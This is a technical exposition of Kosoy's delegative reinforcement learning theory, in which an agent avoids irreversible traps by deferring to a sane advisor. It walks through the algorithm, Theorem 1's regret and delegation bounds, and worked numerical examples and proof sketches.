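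Until the advisor commits, both environments respond to every action with the same observation, which brings no reward. The advisors toss the same coin, so watching them gives no evidence either. They differ only in when they commit, which depends on how many right actions have come before. But neither commits before about round 0.69H, because until then waiting one more round and taking the right action always increases what the commitment will earn. The agent therefore has to choose between a and b without any information for about the first 0.69H rounds.

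If the agent has alternated between a and b until then, half of its actions are wrong in either environment. Even if it then learned which environment it was in and took only right actions until the best time to commit, its utility would be about 0.15 instead of 0.25. If it has always taken a, it loses nothing in the first environment, but its utility in the second is at most 0.1. Whatever mixture it chooses, its normalised regret is at least 0.07 in one of the two environments, however long the horizon, so the pair is not learnable.

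In a finite MDP, the agent finds out about a recoverable mistake soon enough to correct it. When it draws a false hypothesis and follows it for an interval, either its rewards are about as high as they would have been under the true one, or the shortfall is evidence against the false hypothesis. In the counterexample, the agent earns nothing before the commitment, whichever hypothesis it follows, so it gets no such evidence. Each wrong action loses the agent only one reward, so it is not a trap. But about 0.69H of them together lose everything the agent could have earned, and the agent sees the loss only after it can no longer do anything about it.

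This can't happen in an MDP with a fixed, finite number of states, because the states would have to record how often the agent has taken a and b, and these counts grow with the horizon.

The counterexample does not contradict the earlier theorem, which allows arbitrary environments. In the first environment, a β-rational advisor must take a strictly more often than b, so it cannot just toss a fair coin. If β grows faster than H^(2/3), the agent can detect this preference in fewer than 0.69H rounds at long horizons. Kosoy's two conditions on the advisor therefore give the agent different information. A β-rational advisor reveals which action is better, while a sane one reveals only what is safe and leaves the agent to learn the rest from its rewards.

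Kosoy considered requiring the advisor to avoid small losses far in the future, but feared that this would be too strict. The alternative was to restrict the environments. Kosoy expected the theory to cover finite MDPs in which the agent cannot fully observe the state, and some infinite ones with enough structure. Kosoy also hoped to use incomplete models, which leave part of the environment's behaviour unspecified. The counterpart of an MDP might then be a game against an arbitrary opponent.

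### When waiting is itself a fatal mistake

The other limit, also for finite MDPs, is that the October theorem only protects against dangers the agent might create. People may also want an agent to deal with a danger that already exists, but Kosoy conceded that the theorem could not model this because it assumes an advisor who can already avoid any catastrophe.

The difficulty comes from the definition of sanity. Suppose each round carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of permanent ruin, and removing the danger takes ten rounds of the right actions. The probability of surviving is 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.990. Wasting one round lowers it to 0.999¹¹, or about 0.989. This difference does not shrink as the horizon grows. At a horizon of a million, it amounts to about 990 rewards, whereas a wasted round without any danger loses at most one reward. Wasting a round therefore lies outside A⁰, and a sane advisor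 must never do it. The advisor already has to remove the danger as fast as possible, so the agent can't improve on them in the one task for which people need it.

On 17 November 2017, Kosoy proposed a way around this. Each candidate MDP has three kinds of state: dangerous ones, in which a catastrophe can happen; safe ones, in which someone has already removed the danger; and corrupt ones, in which the advisor or the reward signal is unreliable. In safe states, the advisor must be sane as before. In dangerous states, Kosoy judges the advisor by an imaginary version of the environment without the ongoing risk. The real environment behaves like the imaginary one with probability 1 − δ in each round, and with probability δ anything may happen. The advisor may also do anything with probability δ in each dangerous round.

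Apart from these exceptions, the advisor has to meet three requirements in dangerous states:

- They never enter a corrupt state.
- They take no action that lowers long-run value, calculated as though the agent earned nothing until it reached safety.
- They take the next step of an optimal policy for removing the danger with probability greater than ε.

A wasted round is now acceptable because it does not reduce long-run reward in the imaginary environment. The advisor may stay in danger for a very long time, as long as escape remains possible.

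The regret bound depends on the horizon H, on the rate δ at which catastrophes can strike, and on m, the average number of rounds that the optimal policy needs to reach a safe state. Kosoy treats ε, the number of hypotheses and the environments after the danger as fixed. In the most interesting case, catastrophes would strike many times within one horizon and the optimal policy removes the danger in a small fraction of it. The normalised regret is then of order

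δ · m^(1/4) · H^(3/4).

The expression follows from a version of the October bound. Kosoy proves it by changing the rewards so that the agent earns at most half a reward per round in danger and a full one in safety. The normalised regret is then of order (m/H)^(1/4), so the total regret is of order m^(1/4) · H^(3/4). The agent loses at least half a reward in each unnecessary round in danger, so it spends at most about m^(1/4) · H^(3/4) extra rounds there. Multiplying this number by δ, the risk per round, gives the bound.

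Suppose H is 10¹², m is 10,000 and δ is 10⁻¹¹. Ignoring constants, the bound is 0.1. The optimal policy has only a one in ten million chance of meeting a catastrophe. If nobody ever removes the danger, a catastrophe comes after 10¹¹ rounds on average, a tenth of the horizon, and the agent earns only about a tenth of the possible reward. If catastrophes are ten times as frequent, the bound becomes useless because it reaches 1, the largest possible regret.

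In Kosoy's example of an agent that does much better than its advisor, each action edits a string of zeros and ones. The string starts empty, and an action either adds a digit or deletes the last one. In every round, a catastrophe strikes with probability δ. Once the string has n digits, trying to add another executes it. Executing one particular string removes the danger, and executing any other brings on the catastrophe. The agent has N candidates for the right string, and N stays fixed as n grows.

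The advisor adds and deletes digits at random, so they take on the order of 2ⁿ rounds to reach the right string. They execute the right string with probability ε and a wrong one with a small probability δ, and otherwise delete a digit. The advisor can therefore recognise the solution but not find it efficiently. The agent can write out its candidates one after another and delegate at the end of each. If the advisor keeps deleting, the candidate is probably wrong, and the agent moves on to the next.

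Kosoy lets the horizon grow as n⁶ and sets δ to n⁻⁵. As n grows, the probability that the advisor acting alone meets a catastrophe approaches 1, while the agent's probability is at most of order n^(−1/4). With n = 30, the advisor would need roughly a billion rounds, and a catastrophe occurs about once every 24 million rounds. An agent that tested ten candidates in 1,000 rounds would run a risk of about 0.004 per cent. The general bound of n^(−1/4) is 43 per cent for n = 30, ignoring constants, and falls below 10 per cent only when n exceeds 10,000. The bound is enough to show that the agent's risk goes to 0, but it is far too loose to estimate the risk in a particular case.

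The strings can also stand for plans of action, which the advisor approves or rejects. Kosoy compares this to the approval-directed agents proposed by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, which choose actions based on whether their overseer would approve.

Extending the result to infinite classes is harder. In October, each environment stayed the same as the horizon grew, so the agent could wait before considering it. Here δ and m change with the horizon, so the probability the agent initially assigns to an environment affects the bound. Kosoy left the details for later.

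The advisor must also still be fully sane once the danger is over. Kosoy considered this fairly realistic, because the agent only has to be able to bring about some arrangement of the world that the advisor would endorse, that destroys little value, and that leaves no danger only the agent could prevent. But the condition allows errors only in dangerous states, so an advisor who makes a fatal mistake once in every million rounds in a safe state still violates it.

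## 2018 to 2019: the published algorithm and what it guarantees

Kosoy's February 2018 refinement of the October bound, *More precise regret bound for DRL*, repeats the proof and keeps track of every factor except one constant. A simplified version became the algorithm and main theorem of *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, which Kosoy presented in 2019 at a workshop on safe machine learning at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). In *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, Krakovna (2019), one of the organisers, counted Kosoy's paper among the five on long-term safety, out of 35 accepted.

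The paper covers less than the essays. Its agent observes the state directly, whereas in the essays each hypothesis could derive the state from the history in its own way. The paper also leaves out states in which the advisor or the reward signal becomes unreliable. Kosoy omitted these for lack of space, according to *New paper* (2019), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which supported the work. The paper also omits the results on dangers that already exist. MIRI adds that the protection against traps also covers an agent that might modify itself in a harmful way.

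### How the agent decides whether to act or delegate

Before the agent starts, it needs a policy for each hypothesis. In every state, the policy for a hypothesis takes an action that is optimal in the long run if the hypothesis is true, and that the advisor described by the hypothesis takes with probability above ε. Such an action always exists if the advisor is ε-sane. The agent then gives each of the N hypotheses a probability of 1/N and repeats the following steps for ever:

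1. At the start of every interval of T rounds, it draws one hypothesis at random in proportion to its current beliefs.
2. In each round, it looks up which action the policy for the drawn hypothesis takes in the current state. This is its intended action.
3. For every surviving hypothesis, it looks up how likely the advisor is to take the intended action in this state. If the probability is positive under all of them, the agent takes the action itself. If it is 0 under even one, the agent delegates.
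4. It observes the new state and, if it delegated, the advisor's action. It multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of this observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
5. It drops every hypothesis whose probability is now below η and rescales the rest.

The agent checks its intended action using only its own hypotheses about what the advisor might do, without contacting the advisor.

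Suppose the agent has two hypotheses, each with probability 1/2. It delegates and sees the advisor take an action that has probability 0.8 under the first hypothesis and 0.1 under the second. If the new state is equally likely under both, the agent's beliefs become 0.89 and 0.11. If the same thing happens again, they become 0.985 and 0.015, and with η = 0.05 the agent drops the second hypothesis. When the agent acts alone, it updates its beliefs only on the new state.

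Sometimes the agent drops the hypothesis it is following before the interval ends, and it doesn't draw a new one until then. For the remaining rounds, it takes any action that the advisor has a positive probability of taking under every surviving hypothesis, and it delegates if there is none. If several actions qualify, the agent in Kosoy's pseudocode takes the last one on the list, even if it is a bad one. In the example, if the agent drops the second hypothesis while following it, it becomes certain of the first. Until the next draw, though, it may still take any action that the advisor sometimes takes under the first hypothesis, including wasteful ones. Each such period lasts fewer than T rounds, and there are at most N − 1 of them.

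As in the 2017 algorithm, the threshold η keeps very unlikely hypotheses from forcing the agent to delegate. It has to be below 1/N so that at least one hypothesis always survives, since the most probable of the N hypotheses has a probability of at least 1/N. If the agent has wrongly dropped the true hypothesis, it may later observe something that is impossible under all the remaining ones, and the update then divides by zero. Kosoy lets the agent do anything in that case, such as going back to uniform beliefs, because the proof already counts the loss of the true hypothesis as a failure.

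### What counts as a safe action

The algorithm treats an action as safe if the advisor might take it under every surviving hypothesis, and the agent takes only safe actions without delegating. As long as the true hypothesis survives, the real advisor might therefore take any action that the agent takes alone. Since a sane advisor never takes an action that destroys long-run value, the agent doesn't either.

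The agent has the transition probabilities but doesn't use them to decide what is safe. Suppose two corridors lead to the same room and are harmless under both of the agent's hypotheses, but the advisor always uses the left one under the first hypothesis and the right one under the second. Whichever corridor the agent intends to use, the advisor never uses it under one of the hypotheses, so the agent delegates. The delegation is unnecessary for safety, but the agent learns from it which hypothesis is true.

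The check does not depend on how often the advisor takes the action. An action that the advisor takes once in a thousand rounds under every hypothesis passes, just like one it takes every time. The agent can therefore outperform a clumsy advisor, because if such an action is the best one under the drawn hypothesis, the agent can take it whenever it is in that state, however rarely the advisor does.

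### The two-environment example, run by hand

In the example where every learner without an advisor fails, the safe action in the starting state s₁ is a under the first hypothesis and b under the second. Suppose the advisor always takes the safe action.

The agent starts with a probability of 1/2 for each hypothesis and draws one. If it draws the first, it intends to take a, but it delegates because the advisor never takes a under the second hypothesis. If it draws the second, it intends to take b, but it also delegates because the advisor never takes b under the first.

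Suppose the first hypothesis is true. The advisor takes a, and the state remains s₁. This observation has probability 1 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second, so the agent's belief in the first rises from 1/2 to 1. If the agent had drawn the first hypothesis, it now takes a, because no remaining hypothesis excludes it. If it had drawn the second, which the observation has ruled out, it looks for an action that the advisor might take under the first, and the only one is a. In both cases, the agent takes a in every round from the second on without delegating, and its regret is zero at every horizon.

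A less competent advisor only delays the outcome. Suppose there is a third action, c, that costs one reward and changes nothing else. Under both hypotheses, the advisor takes c in s₁ with probability 0.9 and the correct one of a and b with probability 0.1. The agent learns nothing when the advisor takes c, because c is equally likely under both hypotheses, so it keeps delegating until the advisor takes a or b. This takes ten delegations on average and loses about nine rewards, regardless of the horizon.

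But a tiny change to the advisor makes the algorithm no better than tossing a coin. Suppose the advisor chooses only between a and b, and takes the fatal one by mistake with a probability of one in a billion. Both actions then have a positive probability under both hypotheses, so both pass the check. The agent follows whichever hypothesis it has drawn, and with probability 1/2 it enters the trap in its first round. Delegating once would have carried a risk of only one in a billion. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because an advisor with any chance of entering a trap is not sane. The agent could avoid the problem by treating very small probabilities as 0 in the check, but the theorem doesn't cover that version either.

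### Theorem 1

For a list of N ≥ 2 hypotheses, Kosoy proves two bounds, one on regret and one on the number of delegations. All hypotheses share the same finite set of states, finite set of actions, starting state and reward function. Each describes the transition probabilities and an advisor who is ε-sane for them. The bounds hold for any threshold η between 0 and 1 and any interval length T of at least one round. With H = 1/(1 − γ) for the horizon, the average regret over the N hypotheses is at most

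C · [ηN + t̄/T + √(T ln N/(ηH)) + (T ln N/(η²H)) · (1/ε + |A|)].

For every whole number K, the probability that the agent ever delegates more than K times, again averaged over the hypotheses, is at most

C · [ηN + (ln N/(Kη)) · (1/ε + |A|)].

Here |A| is the number of actions. C is a constant that is the same for all problems, and the paper does not give its value. The quantity t̄ is the recoverable-error cost, which measures how expensive it is to make a mistake that can be undone. The four terms in the regret bound limit four kinds of loss:

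- ηN covers the risk that the agent drops the true hypothesis, after which it may do anything.
- t̄/T covers the long-term effects of recoverable mistakes, which may leave the agent badly placed at the end of an interval.
- √(T ln N/(ηH)) covers the rewards that the agent misses within an interval because it is following a false hypothesis.
- The last term covers intervals in which the agent delegates.

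A smaller η reduces the first of these losses but raises the bounds on the last two. Longer intervals reduce the loss from recoverable mistakes but keep the agent following a false hypothesis for longer.

As an example, take ten hypotheses, four actions, ε = 0.1, t̄ = 10 and a horizon of a trillion rounds, and set η = 0.001 and T = 1,000. Ignoring the constant C, the terms are 0.01, 0.01, 0.0015 and 0.032, so the average regret is at most about 0.054. The probability that the agent delegates more than 3.2 million times, or about three times per million rounds, is at most about 0.02.

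The delegation bound covers every delegation in the agent's infinite life and doesn't include the horizon. It limits a probability rather than the expected number of delegations because the agent may drop the true hypothesis, and the proof doesn't limit how often it delegates after that. In the example, half of the 0.02 comes from this possibility, and raising K would not reduce that half.

The theorem also requires the horizon to be long enough that each hypothesis's long-run optimal actions are optimal for the agent. Suppose the agent can choose between a reward of 1/2 in every round and a second option that gives 0 for ten rounds and 1 in every round after that. The second option is better in the long run, but it is optimal for the agent only if γ¹⁰ > 1/2, which means γ above about 0.933 and a horizon above about 15.

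### The cost of a recoverable error

Let V(s, θ) be the normalised utility that the best policy can obtain from state s when the discount factor is θ. For an environment M, Kosoy defines

t_M(γ) = the largest value of |dV(s, θ)/dθ|, over all states s and all θ between γ and 1.

The quantity t̄ is the average of t_M(γ) over the N hypotheses. The derivative measures how much a state's value depends on the agent's patience. A temporary setback matters less as the agent becomes more patient, so the value rises towards its long-run level, and it rises more steeply when the setback is longer.

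For example, suppose a wrong action takes the agent to a state from which it needs ten rounds without reward to reach a state where the reward is always 1. The value of the bad state is θ¹⁰, whose derivative, 10θ⁹, approaches 10 as θ approaches 1. So t_M is 10, the number of rewards the agent loses by the mistake. In general, the value of a state at discount factor γ differs from its long-run value by at most t_M/H. If two states have the same long-run value, their values at γ therefore differ by at most 2t_M/H, or 2t_M rewards in total.

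A trap does not increase t̄ in this way. In the two-environment example, s₁ has value 1 and s₂ has value 0 for every discount factor, so both derivatives are 0 and t̄ is 0. Falling into the trap would lose almost all the value and could not be undone, but the agent avoids it by delegating.

Regret bounds for environments without traps contain a similar quantity, the bias span, which measures how much more total reward the agent can collect by starting in the best state instead of the worst. Kosoy also relates t_M to the time that an environment takes to settle down. Under the optimal policy, the state eventually either follows a fixed long-run distribution or cycles through several of them. If the distance from this pattern after n rounds is at most Fλⁿ, where λ is below 1, and the longest cycle has P rounds, then

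t_M ≤ F(1 + λ)/(1 − λ) + P.

With F = 1, P = 1 and λ = 0.9, the limit is 20. With λ = 0.99, the environment takes about ten times as long to settle, and the limit is 200. *More precise regret bound for DRL* proves the limit by splitting the expected rewards into a repeating pattern and the deviations from it. The value of the repeating pattern changes with θ at a rate of at most the length of its cycle. The deviations add at most the other term, because they shrink by a factor of λ every round.

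### Why always delegating isn't enough

An agent that always delegates does only as well as its advisor, so the regret bound is meaningful even without the limit on delegations. Kosoy illustrates this with a multi-armed bandit, where the agent repeatedly chooses between several options and its choice doesn't affect later rounds. Nothing is irreversible, so every action is safe, and an advisor who chooses at random is ε-sane for any ε below 1/|A|.

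Suppose there are ten options, one of which always gives a reward of 1 while the others give 0. The random advisor picks the rewarding option in a tenth of the rounds, so an agent that always delegates has a utility of 0.1 and a regret of 0.9, however long the horizon. For any other set of options, its regret also stays at a fixed level above zero, unless all the options give the same reward.

By contrast, Kosoy's agent never delegates if the advisor chooses at random under every hypothesis. Every action then has a positive probability under all the hypotheses, so it passes the check and the agent treats it as safe. The agent tries the option that is best under the hypothesis it has drawn and uses the resulting rewards to rule out false hypotheses, which is ordinary posterior sampling.

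### What the agent needs in advance

The agent needs the complete list of hypotheses, which must include the true one. Each hypothesis specifies the probability of every transition and the probability that the advisor takes each action in each state. With 1,000 states and ten actions, that is ten million transition probabilities and ten thousand advisor probabilities. Covering every combination of answers to ten independent yes-or-no questions about the environment would take 1,024 hypotheses. Someone must also work out a long-run optimal policy for each hypothesis before the agent starts.

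The agent must also know the reward of every state, which has to be the same under every hypothesis.

The remaining inputs are the discount factor γ and the settings η and T. Kosoy chooses η and T based on γ, N, |A|, ε and t̄. The designer doesn't need to measure ε or t̄ separately, because both follow from the list of hypotheses. Any number below the smallest probability with which an advisor on the list takes the best action can serve as ε, and t̄ comes from the value functions of the candidate environments. If the designer miscalculates either of them, the theorem still holds with the correct values, since it covers every η and T, but the settings will be less suitable and the bound weaker. A mistake about which actions the advisor never takes is more serious, because the agent uses this information to decide what is safe.

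Kosoy notes that the algorithm is not "anytime", meaning that the agent has to know the horizon in advance, because suitable values of η and T depend on it. In the example with ten hypotheses, η = 0.001 and T = 1,000 were reasonable for a horizon of a trillion rounds. With the same settings and a horizon of a billion, the last term of the regret bound is 32, so the bound is useless. With a much longer horizon, the terms that contain H become negligible, but ηN and t̄/T still add up to 0.02, so the bound on total regret grows linearly with the horizon. To make normalised regret go to 0, the designer has to lower η and raise T as the horizon grows.

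Only these two settings depend on the horizon, since the policies for the individual hypotheses already use long-run optimal actions.

Kosoy's *Dimensional regret without resets* (November 2018) considers removing this dependence for posterior sampling in environments without traps, and calls an anytime version "probably possible" if the interval length changes over time. An agent that faces traps would also have to lower η over time, but lowering it later cannot undo the damage if the agent has already dropped the true hypothesis under a higher η and entered a trap as a result.

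## Why the agent delegates only a limited number of times

The second bound in Theorem 1 limits how many times the agent delegates to the advisor over its lifetime. Kosoy proves it with the entropy argument, which requires a lower bound on the expected information gain from each delegation. The argument also assumes that the agent's beliefs are the correct probabilities given what it has seen, an assumption that fails if the agent drops unlikely hypotheses.

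Kosoy compares the proof to one in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014), which studies posterior sampling in problems where actions do not affect later rounds. Russo and Van Roy show that the limit on total information gain holds even though the agent chooses each action based on earlier observations, because each gain counts only what the agent did not already know. They measure uncertainty about which action is best, whereas Kosoy measures uncertainty about which hypothesis is true.

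### What one delegation reveals

The agent usually delegates because its intended action, a*, has failed the check. It chose a* based on the hypothesis it has drawn, under which the advisor takes a* with probability above ε. The failed check means that under some other surviving hypothesis the advisor never takes a*. Both hypotheses have probability at least η, since the agent would otherwise have dropped them.

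Before it sees what the advisor does, the agent can forecast the advisor's action by averaging over its beliefs. Let p be the forecast probability that the advisor takes a*. The true probability is 0 under one hypothesis and above ε under the other, so p must be off by more than ε/2 under at least one of them.

A quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how wrong it is. If an event has probability x under a hypothesis and p in the forecast, the divergence is

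d(x, p) = x ln(x/p) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − p)).

The divergence is 0 if x = p and positive otherwise. Russo and Van Roy list the fact that connects it to entropy: the expected information gain from an observation equals the average divergence between each hypothesis's prediction and the forecast, weighted by the agent's beliefs. Looking only at whether the advisor takes a*, and ignoring which other action they might take, cannot increase this average, so it gives a lower bound on the information gain.

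Take ε = 0.1 as an example. If p is above 0.0373, the hypothesis that excludes a* has a divergence of at least d(0, 0.0373) = 0.038. If p is below 0.0373, the drawn hypothesis has a divergence of at least d(0.1, 0.0373), which is also 0.038. Kosoy chooses the dividing line to make the two equal. Whichever case applies, a hypothesis with a probability of at least η contributes a divergence of at least 0.038, so the expected gain is at least 0.038η. For general ε, Kosoy's Proposition 3 gives a gain of at least

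η · ln(1 + ε(1 − ε)^(1/ε − 1)),

which is never less than ηε/e, where e is 2.718….

The agent may also delegate because it has dropped the hypothesis it was following and no single action is possible for the advisor under every remaining hypothesis. The action the forecast rates most likely has a probability of at least 1/|A|, where |A| is the number of actions. At least one remaining hypothesis excludes this action, and its divergence from the forecast is at least d(0, 1/|A|), which is more than 1/|A|. The gain is therefore at least η/|A|, which is why the number of actions appears in the theorem. If ε is at most 1/|A|, the lower limit ηε/e on the gain holds for both kinds of delegation. If ε is larger, the limit holds with ε replaced by 1/|A|.

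The proof uses the requirement that a sane advisor take the intended action with probability above ε under the drawn hypothesis, but not the requirement that it avoid traps. An agent with a reckless advisor would therefore also delegate a limited number of times, though the advisor might lead it into a trap.

### From information to a count

Proposition 4 divides the initial entropy, ln N, by this minimum gain. The expected number of delegations is therefore at most

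e · ln N/(ηε).

In the earlier example, with ten hypotheses, four actions, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.001, the agent delegates at most about 63,000 times, however long it runs.

This limit is an average over the N hypotheses. Kosoy's first version of the proof, in October 2017, stated the same limit for each hypothesis separately, but the entropy argument does not support that. Expected gains cannot be negative if the truth is drawn from the agent's own beliefs, but they can be if one particular hypothesis is true. For example, if the agent gives two hypotheses probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the second is true, the evidence tends to move the agent towards an even split, which raises its entropy. The 2019 paper states the limit as an average. As with regret, the limit for any single hypothesis is N times as large.

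The October version shows more clearly how little the limit on delegations depends on the rest of the algorithm. There, Kosoy proves the limit for a separate routine that decides whether the agent delegates or takes an action proposed by some other rule. The limit holds for any such rule, in any environment, and for advisors whose behaviour depends on the whole history, so it does not require a finite MDP.

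The limit on delegations is compatible with Kosoy's counterexample in which the agent must commit at the right time, because a small number of delegations doesn't imply small regret. In that example, the advisor tosses the same coin to choose between a and b under both hypotheses, so both actions pass the check and the agent has no reason to delegate until it is time to commit.

### What happens if the agent drops the truth

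Once the agent has dropped the true hypothesis, its beliefs are no longer correct probabilities and the limit can fail completely. Suppose that there are three hypotheses and that η is 0.01. The agent soon reaches a state in which it can take actions a, b or c, and c leaves it where it is. The hypotheses differ in what the advisor does there:

- Under the a-hypothesis, the advisor takes a with probability 0.1 and c otherwise.
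- Under the b-hypothesis, the advisor takes b with probability 0.1 and c otherwise.
- Under the c-hypothesis, the advisor always takes c.

In the first round, before the agent reaches this state, a light turns red with probability 0.002 under the c-hypothesis and 0.5 under the other two.

Suppose the c-hypothesis is true and the light happens to turn red. The probability of the c-hypothesis falls from a third to 0.2 per cent, and the agent drops it. From then on, the agent intends to take a or b, depending on which hypothesis it has drawn. The other remaining hypothesis excludes that action, so the agent delegates. The advisor takes c, which is equally likely under both remaining hypotheses, so the agent's beliefs don't change and it keeps delegating for ever.

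The agent believes each of these delegations has an expected gain of 0.069, because it sees a one in ten chance that the advisor will take a or b and settle the matter. The actual chance is zero. If the c-hypothesis is true, this situation arises with a probability of only 0.002, but that is enough to make the expected number of delegations infinite.

Kosoy avoids the problem by using an imaginary environment, as in the 2017 proof. In this environment, the agent receives an extra signal after each update. If the probability of the true hypothesis has just fallen below η, the signal identifies that hypothesis. Otherwise, the signal is blank.

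The signal makes dropping a hypothesis a correct inference. Suppose the probabilities of three hypotheses have just fallen below η and the signal stays blank. If one of the three were true, the signal would have named it, so the agent can conclude that all three are false. Bayes' rule then requires setting their probabilities to 0 and rescaling the rest, as the real algorithm does. The imaginary agent's beliefs are therefore always correct probabilities, and the entropy argument fully applies to it. If the signal does name a hypothesis, the agent becomes certain of it and never delegates again. In the example with the red light, the imaginary agent learns that the c-hypothesis is true and takes c from then on.

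The real agent receives no such signal, but it behaves exactly like the imaginary one until it drops the true hypothesis. As in the 2017 proof, it can drop at most N − 1 hypotheses, each when its probability is below η, so the probability that it ever drops the true one is at most η(N − 1).

With ten hypotheses and η = 0.001, this is 0.9 per cent. Like the limit on delegations, it is an average over the hypotheses. It does not depend on how long the agent runs, because there is a risk only in rounds when the agent drops a hypothesis.

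### The bound on the probability of many delegations

The last step uses Markov's inequality. If a quantity is never negative and has an average of m, the probability that it exceeds K is at most m/K, since otherwise the cases above K alone would push the average above m. For example, if the agent delegates 100 times on average, the probability that it delegates more than 1,000 times is at most 10 per cent.

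The real agent can delegate more than K times only if the imaginary one does, or if it has dropped the truth. The probability of this is therefore at most

η(N − 1) + (e · ln N/(Kη)) · max(1/ε, |A|).

This is the second bound of Theorem 1, except that the theorem has the sum of 1/ε and |A| instead of the larger of the two. Kosoy does not give a value for the constant C in that bound, but these steps show that C = e is large enough.

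In the example with ten hypotheses, the probability of more than 3.2 million delegations is at most 0.9 + 2.0 = 2.9 per cent, slightly more than the 2 per cent obtained earlier by ignoring the constant.

The theorem gives no guarantee for the remaining 0.9 per cent of cases. Most of them may be harmless, because an agent that has dropped the true hypothesis often has others that are nearly as good. But the agent may also delegate for ever, as in the red-light example, or stop delegating and fall into a trap that only the true hypothesis would have predicted.

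The theorem limits only the total number of delegations, so they can come at any time. If the agent has two hypotheses that differ only about a state it first reaches after a million rounds, it will not delegate before then. The advisor therefore has to remain available for as long as the agent runs, even if the agent needs them only a few times.

### An example in which every cautious agent needs about 1/ε delegations

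The limit on delegations grows as ε shrinks, and no other algorithm could avoid this. A variant of the two-environment example shows why. The agent starts in a state with a reward of 0 and has three actions. Action c changes nothing. In one environment, a leads to a state with a reward of 1 for ever and b to a state with a reward of 0 for ever. In the other environment, a and b are swapped. The advisor takes the right one of a and b with probability ε, and c otherwise. (Strictly, an ε-sane advisor has to do this with a probability slightly above ε, but that makes no difference to the argument.)

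The agent learns nothing when anyone takes c, because c has the same effect in both environments. It can find out which environment it is in only by trying a or b itself, which is risky, or by watching the advisor take one of them. Each delegation reveals the environment with probability ε.

For any agent, let f be the probability that it never sees the advisor take a or b before it gambles. This probability is the same in both environments, because nothing that happens before then differs between them. An agent that hasn't seen the advisor take a or b can either gamble, and pick the wrong action in one of the two environments, or stay in the starting state forever and earn nothing in either. Averaged over the two environments, the probability that it ends up with nothing is therefore at least f/2. To keep this probability below some small number δ, the agent needs f to be at most 2δ.

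The agent sees the answer with probability 1 − f. Since each delegation reveals it with probability ε, the expected number of delegations up to that point is exactly (1 − f)/ε. So the agent needs at least

(1 − 2δ)/ε

delegations on average. With ε = 0.01, an agent that accepts a failure probability of 1 per cent has to delegate at least 98 times on average. Kosoy's agent delegates until the advisor takes a or b, which takes 100 delegations on average, and it never fails.

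The general limit is far higher than this, at about 18,800 delegations for two hypotheses when η = 0.01 and ε = 0.01. The proof covers cases where a hypothesis that excludes the intended action has a probability of only η, so the agent learns very little from each delegation. In this example, both hypotheses keep a probability of 1/2 until the advisor shows which is true, and the expected gain per delegation is 0.0069, nearly 190 times the guaranteed minimum. The example therefore proves that the factor 1/ε is unavoidable, but gives no reason to think the factor 1/η is.

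### An example with a threshold of 1 per cent

Dropping hypotheses matters most when evidence against one can only build up gradually. Suppose the agent is in a state with reward 1/2 and can take action a or action c, which keeps it there. Under an optimistic hypothesis, a leads to a reward of 1 in every later round, and the advisor takes a with probability 0.2. Under a pessimistic hypothesis, a leads to a trap with reward 0, and the advisor never takes a. Each hypothesis starts with probability 1/2, and η is 0.01.

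If the agent draws the optimistic hypothesis, it intends to take a and has to delegate. If the advisor then takes a, the pessimistic hypothesis is refuted at once. Each time the advisor takes c instead, the odds in favour of the optimistic hypothesis are multiplied by 0.8. After 20 delegations without a, the probability of the optimistic hypothesis is 0.8²⁰/(1 + 0.8²⁰), or 1.14 per cent. After 21, it is 0.91 per cent, and the agent drops the hypothesis.

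If the pessimistic hypothesis is true, the agent therefore delegates exactly 21 times and then takes c forever, which is the best it can do. If the optimistic hypothesis is true, the advisor takes a after about five delegations on average. With probability 0.8²¹, or about 0.9 per cent, the advisor instead takes c 21 times in a row. The agent then drops the true hypothesis and gets a reward of 1/2 per round instead of 1.

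The agent cannot make the opposite mistake, because an advisor who never takes action a cannot produce evidence against the pessimistic hypothesis. Averaged over both hypotheses, the agent drops the true hypothesis with a probability of about 0.46 per cent and is expected to delegate about 13 times. The limit on the probability, η(N − 1), is 1 per cent, and the general limit on expected delegations is about 940.

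Lowering η to 0.001 reduces the probability that the agent drops a true optimistic hypothesis to about 0.1 per cent. The general limit increases tenfold, to about 9,400, but the agent only has to see 31 delegations without *a* instead of 21, because each one multiplies the odds by the same factor.

Without a threshold, the probability of the optimistic hypothesis would never reach 0, so even if the pessimistic hypothesis were true, the agent would occasionally draw the optimistic one and delegate again. The expected information gain per delegation, which falls from 0.075 for the first to 0.010 for the twenty-first, would shrink towards 0.

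The 21 delegations can be spread over many rounds. When the agent draws the pessimistic hypothesis, it intends to take c, which the advisor may take under both hypotheses, so it acts alone and learns nothing. Suppose the pessimistic hypothesis is true and the agent draws a new hypothesis every ten rounds. The first time it draws the optimistic hypothesis, it delegates ten times, which lowers that hypothesis's probability to 9.7 per cent. It then takes about ten intervals on average to draw the optimistic hypothesis again, and it delegates ten more times. The probability is now 1.1 per cent, so the agent takes another 88 intervals on average to draw that hypothesis a third time and make its last delegation, roughly 1,000 rounds after the start.

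## How the regret bound is put together

The limit on delegations is also an ingredient of the other half of Theorem 1, which bounds the average regret by a constant times

ηN + t̄/T + √(T ln N/(ηH)) + (T ln N/(η²H)) · (1/ε + |A|).

Each term in the bound comes from a separate step of the proof. Kosoy first bounds the regret of the imaginary agent, which receives a signal revealing the true hypothesis whenever it would otherwise drop that hypothesis. This produces the last three terms. The real agent's risk of dropping the true hypothesis then adds ηN.

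### Judging the agent one interval at a time

The agent follows one hypothesis in each interval of T rounds, so it is convenient to measure its loss one interval at a time, by comparing its rewards with those of a policy that starts the interval in the same state and acts optimally from there. This episodic regret hides the loss from a trap, but Proposition 2 in Kosoy's paper shows that it is nearly accurate for an agent that never takes an action that lowers long-run value.

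The proof uses a series of policies. Policy n copies the agent for the first n intervals and takes long-run optimal actions after that. Policy 0 is optimal from the start, and the policies approach the agent as n grows, so the agent's regret is the sum of the losses from replacing each policy with the next. Policies n and n + 1 behave differently only during one interval, when policy n already acts optimally and policy n + 1 still copies the agent. Both act optimally afterwards, but possibly from different states. The loss from replacing policy n with policy n + 1 therefore consists of the rewards missed during the interval and the difference in value between the states the two policies reach at its end.

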